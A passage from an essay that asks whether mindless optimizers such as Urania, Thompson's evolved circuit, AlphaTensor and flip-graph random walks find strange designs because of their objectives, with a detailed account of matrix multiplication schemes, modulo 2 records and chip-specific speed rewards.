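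What remained was still peculiar. LIGO sends one laser through a beam splitter into both arms, while most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined feed the arms separately from the side and put the beam splitter at the corner of an L. This layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, and it has one fewer quantity to control. It also appears in designs for different targets. Urania sometimes started a search from designs found for another target, and the layout is useful for all of them, so its recurrence need not reflect an unfamiliar way of thinking.

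Adhikari's team needed months to understand one design, which sends the light around an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the detector. They concluded it probably relied on a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. The loop appears to be the three-kilometre filter cavity in the paper's general-purpose design, which Krenn and colleagues compare to a known proposal called variational readout.

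The principle reduces a kind of noise that the light itself creates. Light pushes on mirrors, so random variations in its brightness shake them. The shaking shifts the timing of the light waves, as a gravitational wave does. But the brightness variations are still present in the light, so a detector that reads the right mixture of brightness and timing can largely cancel the noise from the shaking. The right mixture is different at each frequency, and a long filter cavity can supply it because it affects each frequency differently. Krenn and colleagues found that variations in brightness hardly reached the output of the simplified design at any frequency, as this explanation predicts. Unlike the original proposal, the design also sends a little of the light back into the arms, which improves sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4.

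Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of such ideas. Other designs remain obscure. According to a press release carried by Nanowerk (2025), many of the tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers.

None of this shows that the detectors would work if somebody built them, but a laboratory has confirmed one strange design from Krenn's group. Quanta Magazine describes how a similar optimizer designed an experiment for entangling two particles of light that had never interacted. The design was simpler than the established method and used ideas from a separate branch of optics. It looked nothing like that method, and Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong", but a team in China built it in 2024 and it worked.

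Later projects have started to use trained neural networks. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) reports training a network to stand in for the slow simulator. Urania had already produced odd designs without a trained network.

### Yudkowsky on optimizers without minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on human reasoning and the risks of AI, had argued years before that people should expect this sort of surprise. His example in *An Alien God* (2007) was natural selection, which produces organs that look designed but has no mind or foresight. Genes become more common when their effects lead to more copies of themselves. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that serve them, and the nerves must pass back through the retina, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer could turn everything around at once, but evolution would have to do it through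 single mutations, and an animal with a half-converted retina can't see.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, explains why people predict such processes badly. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey, as a group of sensible people might well agree to do. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a laboratory experiment in which, by his account, beetles selected for small populations evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female ones. (Whether the experiment showed this is disputed.) He thinks the biologists never considered cannibalism because a brain leaves out most bad options from the start, rather than listing every option and then rejecting the bad ones, so they never occur to the person. But an option is only bad relative to some set of preferences, and in his words "different optimization processes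 will search in different orders". Someone who predicts what an optimizer will do by asking what would be a good idea therefore leaves out options that seem bad to people but that the optimizer may choose.

The circuit and the detectors strongly support the claim that an optimizer need not be a mind. Thompson's optimizer made random changes to strings of bits and measured a voltage, and Urania repeatedly adjusted a few hundred numbers. Unlike natural selection, though, both relied on people for much of the intelligence. People chose the grid of cells and the template of mirrors, and they repaired the scoring rules when the search found a loophole.

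Mindless optimizers also tend to miss certain kinds of solutions. Thompson's search failed when the score gave no credit for small improvements, for much the same reason that evolution can't turn the retina around. BFGS likewise depends on small changes to show which direction is better. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, describe methods of this kind as having "biases distinct from those of human experts", which seems more accurate than calling them unbiased.

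The evidence for silent filtering is weaker. Thompson's colleagues doubted that the task was possible, and Krenn mistook a correct design for an error. But Krenn and Adhikari were reacting to designs already in front of them, so their reactions show that experts distrust strange options, not that such options never occur to them. Digital designers consciously avoid Thompson's kind of circuit because they couldn't calculate what it would do. And when people have tried about ten layouts out of many millions, lack of time may explain most of what they missed. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask experts for a wide range of proposals before showing them the optimizer's, and neither project did that.

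Where a filter exists, it may belong more to a profession than to people in general. One reader of *Anthropomorphic Optimism* objected that people short of resources have often done things much closer to the beetles' solution, such as enslaving their neighbours and leaving infants to die. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that the idea wouldn't occur to his readers and hadn't occurred to the biologists. Engineering has exceptions too. Thompson cites Grey Walter, who in 1949 got complicated behaviour from small robots with very few components by letting the parts interact more freely than was customary. The Russian physicists worked out their method of reducing noise decades before Urania produced a design that seems to use it.

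## Multiplying 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications

Matrix multiplication suits the replication test because a trained network and a search without one have pursued the same objective, multiplying two small matrices with as few multiplications as possible. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which is related to its Go programs, found a method for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 that uses 47 multiplications. The best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. Random walks with no learned model soon reached 47 as well, and by 2026 they could do it in about a minute.

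### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method of multiplying two matrices computes each entry of the product from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. For 2×2 matrices a and b, the top left entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, where the first index gives the row and the second the column. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the total is eight.

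In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. The table gives his products in the form used in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022). The example multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
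| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give the answer:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ = 22
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ = 43
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50

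A *multiplication scheme* is a fixed recipe of this kind for matrices of a given size, and its *rank* is the number of multiplications it uses. Strassen's scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs 4, so it is a poor way to multiply small matrices of numbers. But it never swaps the order of the factors in a product, so the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so we can use Strassen's scheme once on the blocks and again for each of the seven block products, which takes 49 multiplications in total. If we keep splitting a large n×n matrix in this way, the number of multiplications grows as n to the power 2.807 instead of n cubed. A 4×4 scheme of rank 47 lowers the exponent to 2.777.

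The cp4space post *Matrix multiplication update* points out that Shmuel Winograd had a little-known method for 4×4 matrices that uses only 48 multiplications. The method fails the requirement about order because it assumes that xy = yx. This is not true of matrices in general, so the method can't be nested.

Strassen's scheme is itself peculiar. To compute c₁₁, it uses a₂₂ and b₂₂, which don't appear in the schoolbook formula, and then cancels them. According to Kauers and Moosbauer, Strassen found it by hand, as Julian Laderman did in 1976 with a scheme that multiplies 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications instead of 27. So people who tried to reduce the number of multiplications produced odd schemes too, as we would expect if the objective causes the oddness. For 2×2 matrices they had no alternative, because Winograd proved that six multiplications are not enough, and every scheme with seven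 is Strassen's in different coordinates.

### AlphaTensor's subtraction game

Each product in a scheme has three parts: a combination A of entries from the first matrix, a combination B of entries from the second, and a list C of the places in the answer where the product is added. We can write these together as a *rank-one term*, A⊗B⊗C. Strassen's third product is a₁₁⊗(b₁₂ − b₂₂)⊗(c₁₂ + c₂₂), because m₃ is added to both c₁₂ and c₂₂.

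Matrix multiplication itself corresponds to a three-dimensional table, with a cell for each choice of one entry from a, one from b and one from c. The cell contains 1 if the product of the entries from a and b belongs in that entry of the answer, and 0 otherwise. For 4×4 matrices the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, and 64 of them contain a 1, one for each schoolbook multiplication. A scheme is correct exactly when its terms add up to this table.

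Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for schemes into a single-player game. The player starts with the full table and repeatedly chooses and subtracts a rank-one term until every cell is zero. The chosen terms then make up a correct scheme. The player loses one point per move, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications scores highest. A player who runs out of moves also loses points based on how much of the table remains.

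Modulo 2, each of the three parts of a term is a pattern of sixteen 0s and 1s that are not all 0, so the player of the 4×4 game has 65,535³, or about 280 trillion, possible moves at each turn. As in AlphaDev, a network guides a Monte Carlo tree search and learns from the results. Here the network generates candidate terms to subtract and predicts how many more moves the game will need.

Good solutions to learn from were scarce, so Fawzi and colleagues also made 5 million practice problems, each by adding up random terms to get a table whose solution they already knew. Training on both these and the real games worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tables had different properties from the real ones. They also presented each real problem in about 100,000 random coordinate systems. The table looks different in each system but has the same minimum rank, so the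 network needed to succeed in only one.

A single network learned all the sizes up to 5×5. Training took about a week and 600,000 updates on 64 cores of Google's specialized AI chips, while another 1,600 processes played the games. AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's and Laderman's ranks without having seen their schemes. It then found the 4×4 scheme of rank 47, which works only modulo 2.

Specialists disagreed about how impressive this was. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Josh Alman called it "a very neat result", while Virginia Vassilevska Williams thought it "a little overhyped" and described AlphaTensor as another tool. The article adds that AlphaTensor isn't constrained by human intuition about what a good algorithm looks like and can't explain its choices.

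### What changes modulo 2

A correct scheme has to get all 4,096 cells right. With ordinary numbers, the contributions to each cell must add up to exactly 1 or 0, but modulo 2 the sum only has to be odd where the target is 1 and even where it is 0. For example, an otherwise correct scheme that adds an extra 2a₁₁b₂₁ to c₁₁ is wrong for ordinary numbers but right modulo 2, because the extra term is zero. Signs don't matter modulo 2 either, because −1 and 1 are the same.

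Every scheme with whole-number coefficients therefore also works modulo 2, as Tomar (2026) explains in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*. For example, Laderman's scheme stays valid modulo 2 if we change each −1 to 1. *A 52-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3 x 3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) notes that a scheme may be correct modulo 2 even though no choice of signs makes it correct in general. AlphaTensor's scheme of rank 47 has no version for ordinary numbers, where AlphaTensor did no better than 49, so some of the improvement came from solving the easier problem of multiplying modulo 2.

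Large matrices of 0s and 1s occur in cryptography and in error-correcting codes. In hardware, a multiplication modulo 2 is a single AND gate and an addition is a single XOR gate, so we can measure a scheme by the number of gates it needs. The schoolbook method for one 4×4 product takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 gates. A reader of cp4space worked out that AlphaTensor's formulas need 340 additions as written, which makes 387 gates. Organizing the additions better has since lowered the count. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) gives 170 additions for a scheme of rank 47, which makes 217 gates, still nearly twice the schoolbook number. An engineer building a circuit for a single 4×4 product would have no reason to look for such a scheme. It is useful only when each entry stands for a large block,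 since multiplying two blocks then takes far more work than adding them.

Researchers had nevertheless been working modulo 2 for years, because the coefficients can only be 0 or 1 and many of the schemes found there have versions for ordinary numbers. Marijn Heule, Manuel Kauers and Martina Seidl had applied SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions, to 3×3 matrices. They found more than 17,000 schemes of rank 23, but none of rank 22.

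The 4×4 problem had received less attention. Solvers scale poorly, and Fawzi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no previous approach could handle it. Kauers and his student Jakob Moosbauer had a method that could, but they hadn't tried it on this problem because they believed nobody could beat 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor's result changed their minds, and after a week of computation from scratch they had a scheme of rank 47 unrelated to AlphaTensor's. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that if somebody had told them there was something to find, "we could have done that earlier".

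His remark suggests that the goal was neglected and that AlphaTensor contributed something a later replication can't, by being the first to show that 47 is possible. Knowing this gives a researcher a reason to keep a search running after it has stalled at 49, which DeepMind's researchers didn't have when they started.

### Random walks among correct schemes

Kauers and Moosbauer's method starts from a correct scheme and keeps changing it without ever making it incorrect. The basic change, which they call a *flip*, applies to any two terms that share a factor:

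A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗(B + B′)⊗C + A⊗B′⊗(C′ − C)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the two original terms and two copies of A⊗B′⊗C with opposite signs, which cancel.

We can carry out a flip on the schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices. Two of its eight terms are a₁₁⊗b₁₁⊗c₁₁ and a₁₁⊗b₁₂⊗c₁₂, and they share the factor a₁₁. In the earlier example, where a₁₁ = 1, b₁₁ = 5 and b₁₂ = 6, they put 5 into c₁₁ and 6 into c₁₂. The flip replaces them with these terms:

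- a₁₁⊗(b₁₁ + b₁₂)⊗c₁₁, which puts 1 × 11 = 11 into c₁₁
- a₁₁⊗b₁₂⊗(c₁₂ − c₁₁), which puts 1 × 6 = 6 into c₁₂ and takes 6 away from c₁₁

The results are still 5 and 6, and there are still two multiplications. The scheme looks slightly worse than before, but the new factor b₁₁ + b₁₂ may match a factor elsewhere in the scheme, which would make other flips possible.

A walk may eventually reach a scheme that contains a redundant product. Suppose that three terms share the factor a₁₁ and that their second factors are b₁₁, b₁₂ and b₁₁ + b₁₂. The third product is then the sum of the first two, so the scheme can drop it and use that sum in its place. This step, called a *reduction*, lowers the rank by one.

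The search consists of making random flips and taking any reduction that turns up. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer kept a pool of 20,000 schemes, searched from randomly chosen members until they had 20,000 schemes with one fewer multiplication, and repeated the process with those. They worked modulo 2 because flips need shared factors, and factors match more often when there are fewer possible ones. The search uses no trained network and scores schemes only by counting their multiplications.

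For 2×2 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer mapped every scheme that these moves can reach from the schoolbook one. They found 272, counting schemes that differ only by a symmetry of the problem as the same. Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the schoolbook method, so its strange sums result from eight changes, each of which a school pupil could check.

For 3×3 matrices the walks have to be longer. Kauers and Moosbauer examined nearly 600,000 schemes four steps from the schoolbook one and couldn't reduce any of them, but more than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps reached 23 multiplications. None reached 22, and Tomar has since proved that 22 is impossible modulo 2.

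For 4×4 matrices, walks starting from the schoolbook scheme produced more than 100,000 schemes of rank 47. The cp4space reader counted 414 additions, as written, in the first one that Kauers and Moosbauer published, compared with 340 in AlphaTensor's. By this rough measure, the scheme found without a neural network was even messier than AlphaTensor's.

Kauers and Moosbauer then tested whether their schemes had versions for ordinary numbers. They used Hensel lifting, which adds 2 to some of a scheme's coefficients to try to make it correct modulo 4 as well as modulo 2. Choosing those coefficients means solving linear equations, so a computer can either find a solution or prove that none exists. If this step succeeds, the computer repeats it modulo 8, 16 and so on, until it can work out the coefficients as whole numbers or fractions. None of the rank-47 schemes passed the first step.

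This is good evidence, but not proof, that 47 is peculiar to arithmetic modulo 2. The walks may have missed a scheme that lifts. Kauers and Wood (2025) also point out in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* that the method can't find schemes containing the fraction ½, because 2 equals 0 modulo 2 and dividing by 0 is impossible.

Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, found that walks among 4×4 schemes using only flips sometimes got stuck, and more steps didn't help. They added a "plus" move, which splits a product in two. This makes the scheme temporarily worse but lets the walk escape.

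In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) ran walks with flips and plus moves on a graphics processor, at more than a billion steps a second. They also tried a *generalized flip*, which takes up to five terms that share a factor and checks at once whether one of their products is redundant. They ran each version ten times, starting each time from the schoolbook scheme with 64 multiplications.

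| Version | Runs that reached 47 | Average time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| With generalized flips | 10 of 10 | 39.6 seconds | 7.6–71.2 seconds |
| Without generalized flips | 10 of 10 | 77.7 seconds | 41.8–129.9 seconds |

In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, the version without generalized flips reached 47 multiplications in eight of ten runs.

Comparing these times with AlphaTensor's week on far more hardware unfairly favors the random walks, because AlphaTensor's network learned many sizes at once, while Medley and colleagues had a 2026 program, a newer chip and a known target. The times also depended on the program's settings, one of which controls how persistently it looks for a flip before it makes a plus move. With the best value they tried for this setting, walks reached 47 in 2.6 seconds on average, but with another value none reached it before the program stopped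 them.

The walk tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. At about 1.25 billion steps a second, it could take roughly 100 billion steps in 78 seconds, while there are around 10⁶²⁰ ways to choose 47 terms. It succeeds because every scheme it visits is already correct and because schemes of rank 47 are evidently plentiful. A one-line identity guides the search. For the 4×4 result, the replication test therefore clearly shows that a search without a learned model finds equally strange schemes.

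### The 5×5 record

The first random walks did less well on 5×5 matrices, for which the schoolbook method needs 125 multiplications. AlphaTensor had reduced the record modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer stalled at 97 when they started from the schoolbook scheme, but reached 95 within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's scheme.

| Year | 5×5 record modulo 2 | Method |
|---|---|---|
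| Before 2022 | 98 | earlier computer searches |
| 2022 | 96 | AlphaTensor |
| 2022 | 95 | random flips from AlphaTensor's scheme |
| 2023 | 94 | flips and plus moves, built up from 2×2 |
| 2025 | 93 | flips among symmetric schemes |

AlphaTensor had found a scheme that the random walks of the time could not reach but could easily improve. Kauers and Wood say that a search depends on luck, settings and computing power, but more on where it starts. Here the learned model supplied a much better starting point than people had.

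It kept this advantage for about a year. Arai and colleagues then reached 94 multiplications without using AlphaTensor's scheme. They found a good scheme for 2×2 matrices, enlarged one of the matrices by a single row or column, and started the next search from the enlarged scheme, repeating this until they reached 5×5. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole reached 93 by considering only schemes with certain symmetries. This left far fewer schemes to search, but excluded any without those symmetries. Medley and colleagues still gave 93 as the record in September 2026.

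Speed alone doesn't solve the 5×5 problem. Starting from the schoolbook scheme, which uses 125 multiplications, Medley and colleagues' program got down to only about 108 on average in five minutes. The improvements to 94 and 93 came from easily stated human ideas about where to look: build large schemes from good small ones, and prefer symmetric ones.

Perhaps AlphaTensor's network had learned something similar. Fawzi and colleagues report that training one network on many sizes gave better results than training on each size separately, so what it learned about one size must have helped with others. A random walk doesn't use anything from one size on the next. But we can't tell from the schemes what the network had learned. It may have been a set of regularities that mathematicians would recognize, or something they would find foreign. The second possibility isn't needed to explain the results,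 because people later set better records using rules they understood.

AlphaTensor had lowered the record for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix modulo 2 from 64 multiplications to 63. Kauers and Moosbauer's walks reached 60, starting from the schoolbook scheme.

### Are irregular schemes simply typical?

AlphaTensor also found thousands of schemes that set no record. Before 2022, the only known 4×4 scheme of rank 49 was Strassen's algorithm applied at two levels, first to the matrices split into 2×2 blocks and then to each product of blocks. Fawzi and colleagues found more than 14,000 others that work for ordinary numbers. None of them has this two-level structure, and no two are related by a symmetry of the problem.

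These numbers suggest that orderly schemes are rare among the good ones. If so, a scheme's disorder is almost no evidence about what found it. Results for other sizes and methods suggest the same. For 3×3 matrices, the SAT solvers found over 17,000 schemes of rank 23, and random walks found about 64,000, which still didn't include all of the solvers' schemes. For decades people had known only a few. One of those, Laderman's, has no neighbours, so a walk that began there could not make a single flip.

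More than 14,000 irregular schemes exist, but we can't work out from AlphaTensor's collection what share of all schemes are irregular, because AlphaTensor didn't sample schemes evenly. When Fawzi and colleagues trained a network on ordinary and modulo 2 arithmetic together, it found a different selection of schemes for ordinary numbers than a network trained on ordinary arithmetic alone, though with the same ranks, so the training evidently affects which schemes turn up.

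A scheme can also look disorderly but have a hidden order. Some symmetries of matrix multiplication only reorder a scheme's products, leaving the scheme itself unchanged. Strassen's and Laderman's schemes both have such symmetries. Kauers and Moosbauer found large families of 3×3 schemes, linked by flips, in which the family as a whole is highly symmetric, and they don't know why. A scheme that looks irregular may often lack only the particular kind of order that people build into the schemes they design.

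I think typicality still best explains why the 4×4 schemes look odd. Three quite different methods have produced large collections of them, and two of those methods use no learned model.

 The solvers' collection covers only 3×3 matrices, but the problem there is of the same kind.

### 48 multiplications in other arithmetic

In 2025 another Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a 4×4 scheme of rank 48 that works for ordinary numbers. Like ShinkaEvolve, it uses language models to rewrite programs. The scheme's coefficients include complex numbers, which involve i, the square root of −1, and this seems an unusual way to multiply matrices of ordinary numbers.

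The complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a change of coordinates that leaves AlphaEvolve's scheme with only rational coefficients (whole numbers and fractions). They illustrate the idea in reverse with Strassen's scheme, where a simple change of coordinates fills the scheme with i's but leaves its rank the same. The most alien-looking feature of AlphaEvolve's scheme was therefore an accident of how the system wrote it down. They also found that the scheme has many symmetries, and they mention that someone else had announced a similar result earlier.

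They couldn't remove the fraction ½ from the 48-multiplication scheme. The scheme works wherever division by 2 makes sense, so it fails modulo 2, the only setting where schemes with 47 multiplications are known to work. The usual random walks work modulo 2, so they could never have found this scheme. Kauers and Wood tried walks modulo 3 and modulo 5, where 2 has an inverse, and matched some existing records for various sizes but improved none. Walks modulo 3 can find new schemes that need ½, as Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025) showed for matrices of special forms in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*. Still, the replication test gives a less complete answer for 48 multiplications than for 47.

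Later work has made the scheme of rank 48 more practical. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduces its rounding errors. The first rational version needed 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants, and by October 2026 Dumas and colleagues had cut this to 204. The best scheme of rank 49 needs only 156. If we compare just the dominant terms in the two costs, the newer scheme takes fewer operations in total only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. Converting the matrices beforehand into a form that needs fewer additions, for both methods, brings this down to about 4,500 rows. (AlphaTensor could also pursue speed directly, with a reward for running time on a particular chip.)

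The table gives the records as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Fewest multiplications known | Proved minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | any | 7 | yes |
| 3×3 | modulo 2, or whole-number coefficients | 23 | yes, in 2026 |
| 3×3 | rational coefficients | 23 | no, at least 19 |
| 4×4 | modulo 2 | 47 | no |
| 4×4 | any in which 2 has an inverse | 48 | no |
| 4×4 | whole-number coefficients | 49 | no |
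| 5×5 | modulo 2 | 93 | no |

The proof for 3×3 matrices used exhaustive enumeration. Tomar used theorems to rule out most of the ways in which a scheme of rank 22 could begin, which left 75,327,600 possible sets of first factors. A computer tried to complete each set and failed every time, and the proof assistant Lean checked the result. Therefore, no scheme with whole-number coefficients is shorter than the one Laderman worked out by hand half a century earlier. For 4×4 matrices, nobody has ruled out a scheme with 46 multiplications modulo 2, or one with 47 for ordinary numbers.

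## The same matrix system rewarded for speed on a GPU or TPU

AlphaTensor was also trained to find schemes that run fast on a particular chip. The game stayed the same and the reward changed, so this is close to a test of how much the objective matters. The fastest scheme depended on the chip, and on at least one chip it also depended on the size of the matrices. If AlphaTensor's strange schemes came from a fixed way of thinking about matrices, similar ones should have scored best whatever the reward.

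### A reward for running time

Fawzi and colleagues added a term to the reward at the end of every game that reached a correct scheme. They describe it as the negative of the scheme's measured running time, so faster schemes score higher. The supplement to their paper gives the version they used, a comparison with Strassen's scheme applied at two levels:

speed reward = 5 × (Strassen's time ÷ new scheme's time − 0.8)

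A scheme as fast as Strassen's earned 1 point for speed, and one that was 4% faster earned 1.2. Each multiplication still subtracted a point, so using one fewer raised the reward as much as a 20% gain in speed. The combined reward therefore still strongly favored schemes with few multiplications, and speed mainly decided between schemes with the same number.

The task was to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks of 2,048 × 2,048. The scheme specified how to combine the blocks, and the chip's ordinary routine multiplied each pair. Fawzi and colleagues used an Nvidia V100, which is a graphics processing unit (GPU), and a TPU v2, which Google designed for machine learning. AlphaTensor received no description of either chip. A compiler turned each finished scheme into code for the chip, a server timed the code, and the measured time went into the reward.

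Timing was noisy, mainly because the GPU changes its clock speed as it runs. Repeated measurements of a single scheme's advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%. Fawzi and colleagues therefore timed Strassen's scheme alongside every candidate and retested the most promising ones on up to 17 servers. Otherwise the search might have rewarded schemes that only measured as fast by chance.

The system changed slightly along with the reward. The network gained extra outputs for predicting the speed reward and an extra input listing the moves already made. AlphaTensor also received the speed reward only late in training, after it had found schemes with few multiplications. The GPU and TPU runs are easier to compare with each other, because both had these changes. They differed in the chip and in the number format, which was less precise on the TPU.

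### The gains on each chip

Fawzi and colleagues measured the speed-ups over standard multiplication shown in the table. They tuned AlphaTensor's schemes only for matrices of size 8,192 and then tried them on larger ones.

| Matrix size | V100, Strassen | V100, AlphaTensor | TPU v2, Strassen | TPU v2, AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 10,240 | 6.8% | 10.7% | 9.0% | 12.4% |
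| 12,288 | 10.1% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 14,336 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 16,384 | 13.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 18,432 | 15.3% | 17.9% | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

At size 8,192, AlphaTensor's schemes were about 4% faster than Strassen's on the V100 and 3.5% faster on the TPU. The largest gain in the table is 23.9%, but Strassen's 1969 scheme already gained 21.3% in the same test. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, a blog post by Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), puts the gain at 10–20% over commonly used algorithms. That range is accurate for many of the larger matrices but overstates the V100 result at the size used for tuning.

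Most of the benefit disappeared when each scheme ran on the other chip, with gains over standard multiplication falling to 2.8% and 4.4%. Neither scheme clearly beat Strassen's there, and the GPU scheme was slower than Strassen's on the TPU. Two TPU schemes tuned for different matrix sizes each beat the other at their own size. At size 16,384, the scheme tuned for that size gained 13.5% and the one tuned for 8,192 gained 11.2%. At size 8,192, they gained 9.0% and 10.3%.

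### How more additions can take less time

The winning schemes have 49 multiplications, like Strassen's, but more additions. On paper they do extra work and get nothing for it.

We can count the additions from the number of times a block or a product appears in a scheme's formulas. In Strassen's 2×2 scheme, blocks appear 12 times in the left-hand factors and 12 times in the right-hand ones, and products appear 12 times in the answers. Applying the scheme at two levels squares each of these numbers, which gives 3 × 144 = 432 appearances. A sum of several terms takes one addition fewer than it has terms, and there are 49 + 49 + 16 = 114 sums, so the scheme needs 432 − 114 = 318 additions. (Nesting the formulas instead of writing them out in full would reduce this to 198.)

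The supplement reports between 455 and 636 appearances for the schemes that AlphaTensor found when it was rewarded only for using fewer multiplications. The same subtraction gives the last row of this table, which ignores multiplication by small constants such as 2.

| Scheme for 4×4 blocks | Block multiplications | Block additions |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 48 |
| Strassen at two levels, written out | 49 | 318 |
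| AlphaTensor without the speed reward | 49 | 341–522 |

On the V100, Strassen's scheme was 4.3% faster than the schoolbook method. It would be about 31% faster if running time depended only on arithmetic, because it uses 49 block multiplications instead of 64 and the additions would hardly matter. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 blocks takes about 17.2 billion operations, roughly 4,000 times as many as the 4.2 million needed to add them.

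Much of the difference comes from moving data. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) attributes the shortfall to the extra data accesses needed to read, compute and store intermediate matrices. It counts fewer operations for Strassen's method than for the standard one once matrices have at least 16 rows, but earlier programs for ordinary processors and GPUs became faster only at sizes between 896 and 20,000. The V100 figures allow a rough estimate of how long the additions take. If the schoolbook method's 64 block multiplications take 64 units of time, Strassen's scheme takes 61.4, with 49 spent on multiplications and 12.4 on 318 additions. Each addition then takes about a twenty-sixth as long as a multiplication, far more than its share of the arithmetic.

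To add two blocks, the chip reads both from memory and writes the result back, which makes three transfers. Adding three blocks in two separate steps takes six transfers. But a compiler can merge additions so that the chip adds four blocks in one pass, with four reads and one write. Those three additions take five transfers, one fewer than the two separate additions. The compiler can also merge an addition into the multiplication before it. A scheme with more additions might therefore run faster than one with fewer. Fawzi and colleagues report that the tuned schemes' extra additions suit the way their compiler, XLA, groups operations.

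The compiler also limits what the comparison with Strassen shows. Strassen's scheme was compiled automatically too, and Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that custom code can often do better. In a discussion group for the BLIS matrix library, Brown (2022) recalled Strassen programs that gained more than 10% on ordinary processors, and wondered whether the smaller gains here came from the chip or the implementation.

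AlphaTensor's schemes had more additions than Strassen's under both rewards, as a fixed style would predict. But neither reward discouraged additions much, because counting multiplications ignores them and timing mainly penalizes those that the compiler can't merge. The collection of schemes was also large and varied, which left many to select from by speed. Without any reward for accuracy, for instance, AlphaTensor found one scheme with slightly tighter limits on rounding error than Strassen's, among others with much looser ones. Timing thousands of schemes from random walks and keeping the fastest would be a useful control, because it would show whether the network contributed more than a varied supply of schemes.

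### Tidy answers to structured problems

Fawzi and colleagues also applied AlphaTensor to problems with more structure, where some of its answers were orderly enough for people to extend.

One problem was to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix by a list of numbers, b. Such a matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and every other entry is the negative of its mirror image, so a₂₁ = −a₁₂. The ordinary method takes n² − n multiplications for a matrix with n rows. AlphaTensor's solutions for small sizes suggested this method:

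1. For every pair of positions i < j except the last pair, compute wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ).
2. For every position i, add up column i of the matrix and multiply the sum by bᵢ. Call the result qᵢ.
3. Find the missing w by subtraction, because all the w's together equal all the q's together.
4. For entry i of the answer, add the w's that involve i and subtract qᵢ.

For the matrix with rows (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 3) and (−2, −3, 0) and the vector b = (4, 5, 7), w₁₂ = 1 × 1 = 1 and w₁₃ = 2 × 3 = 6. The q's are 4 × (−3) = −12, 5 × (−2) = −10 and 7 × 5 = 35, which add up to 13, so w₂₃ = 13 − 1 − 6 = 6. The answer is (1 + 6 + 12, 1 + 6 + 10, 6 + 6 − 35) = (19, 17, −23). This takes five multiplications instead of six.

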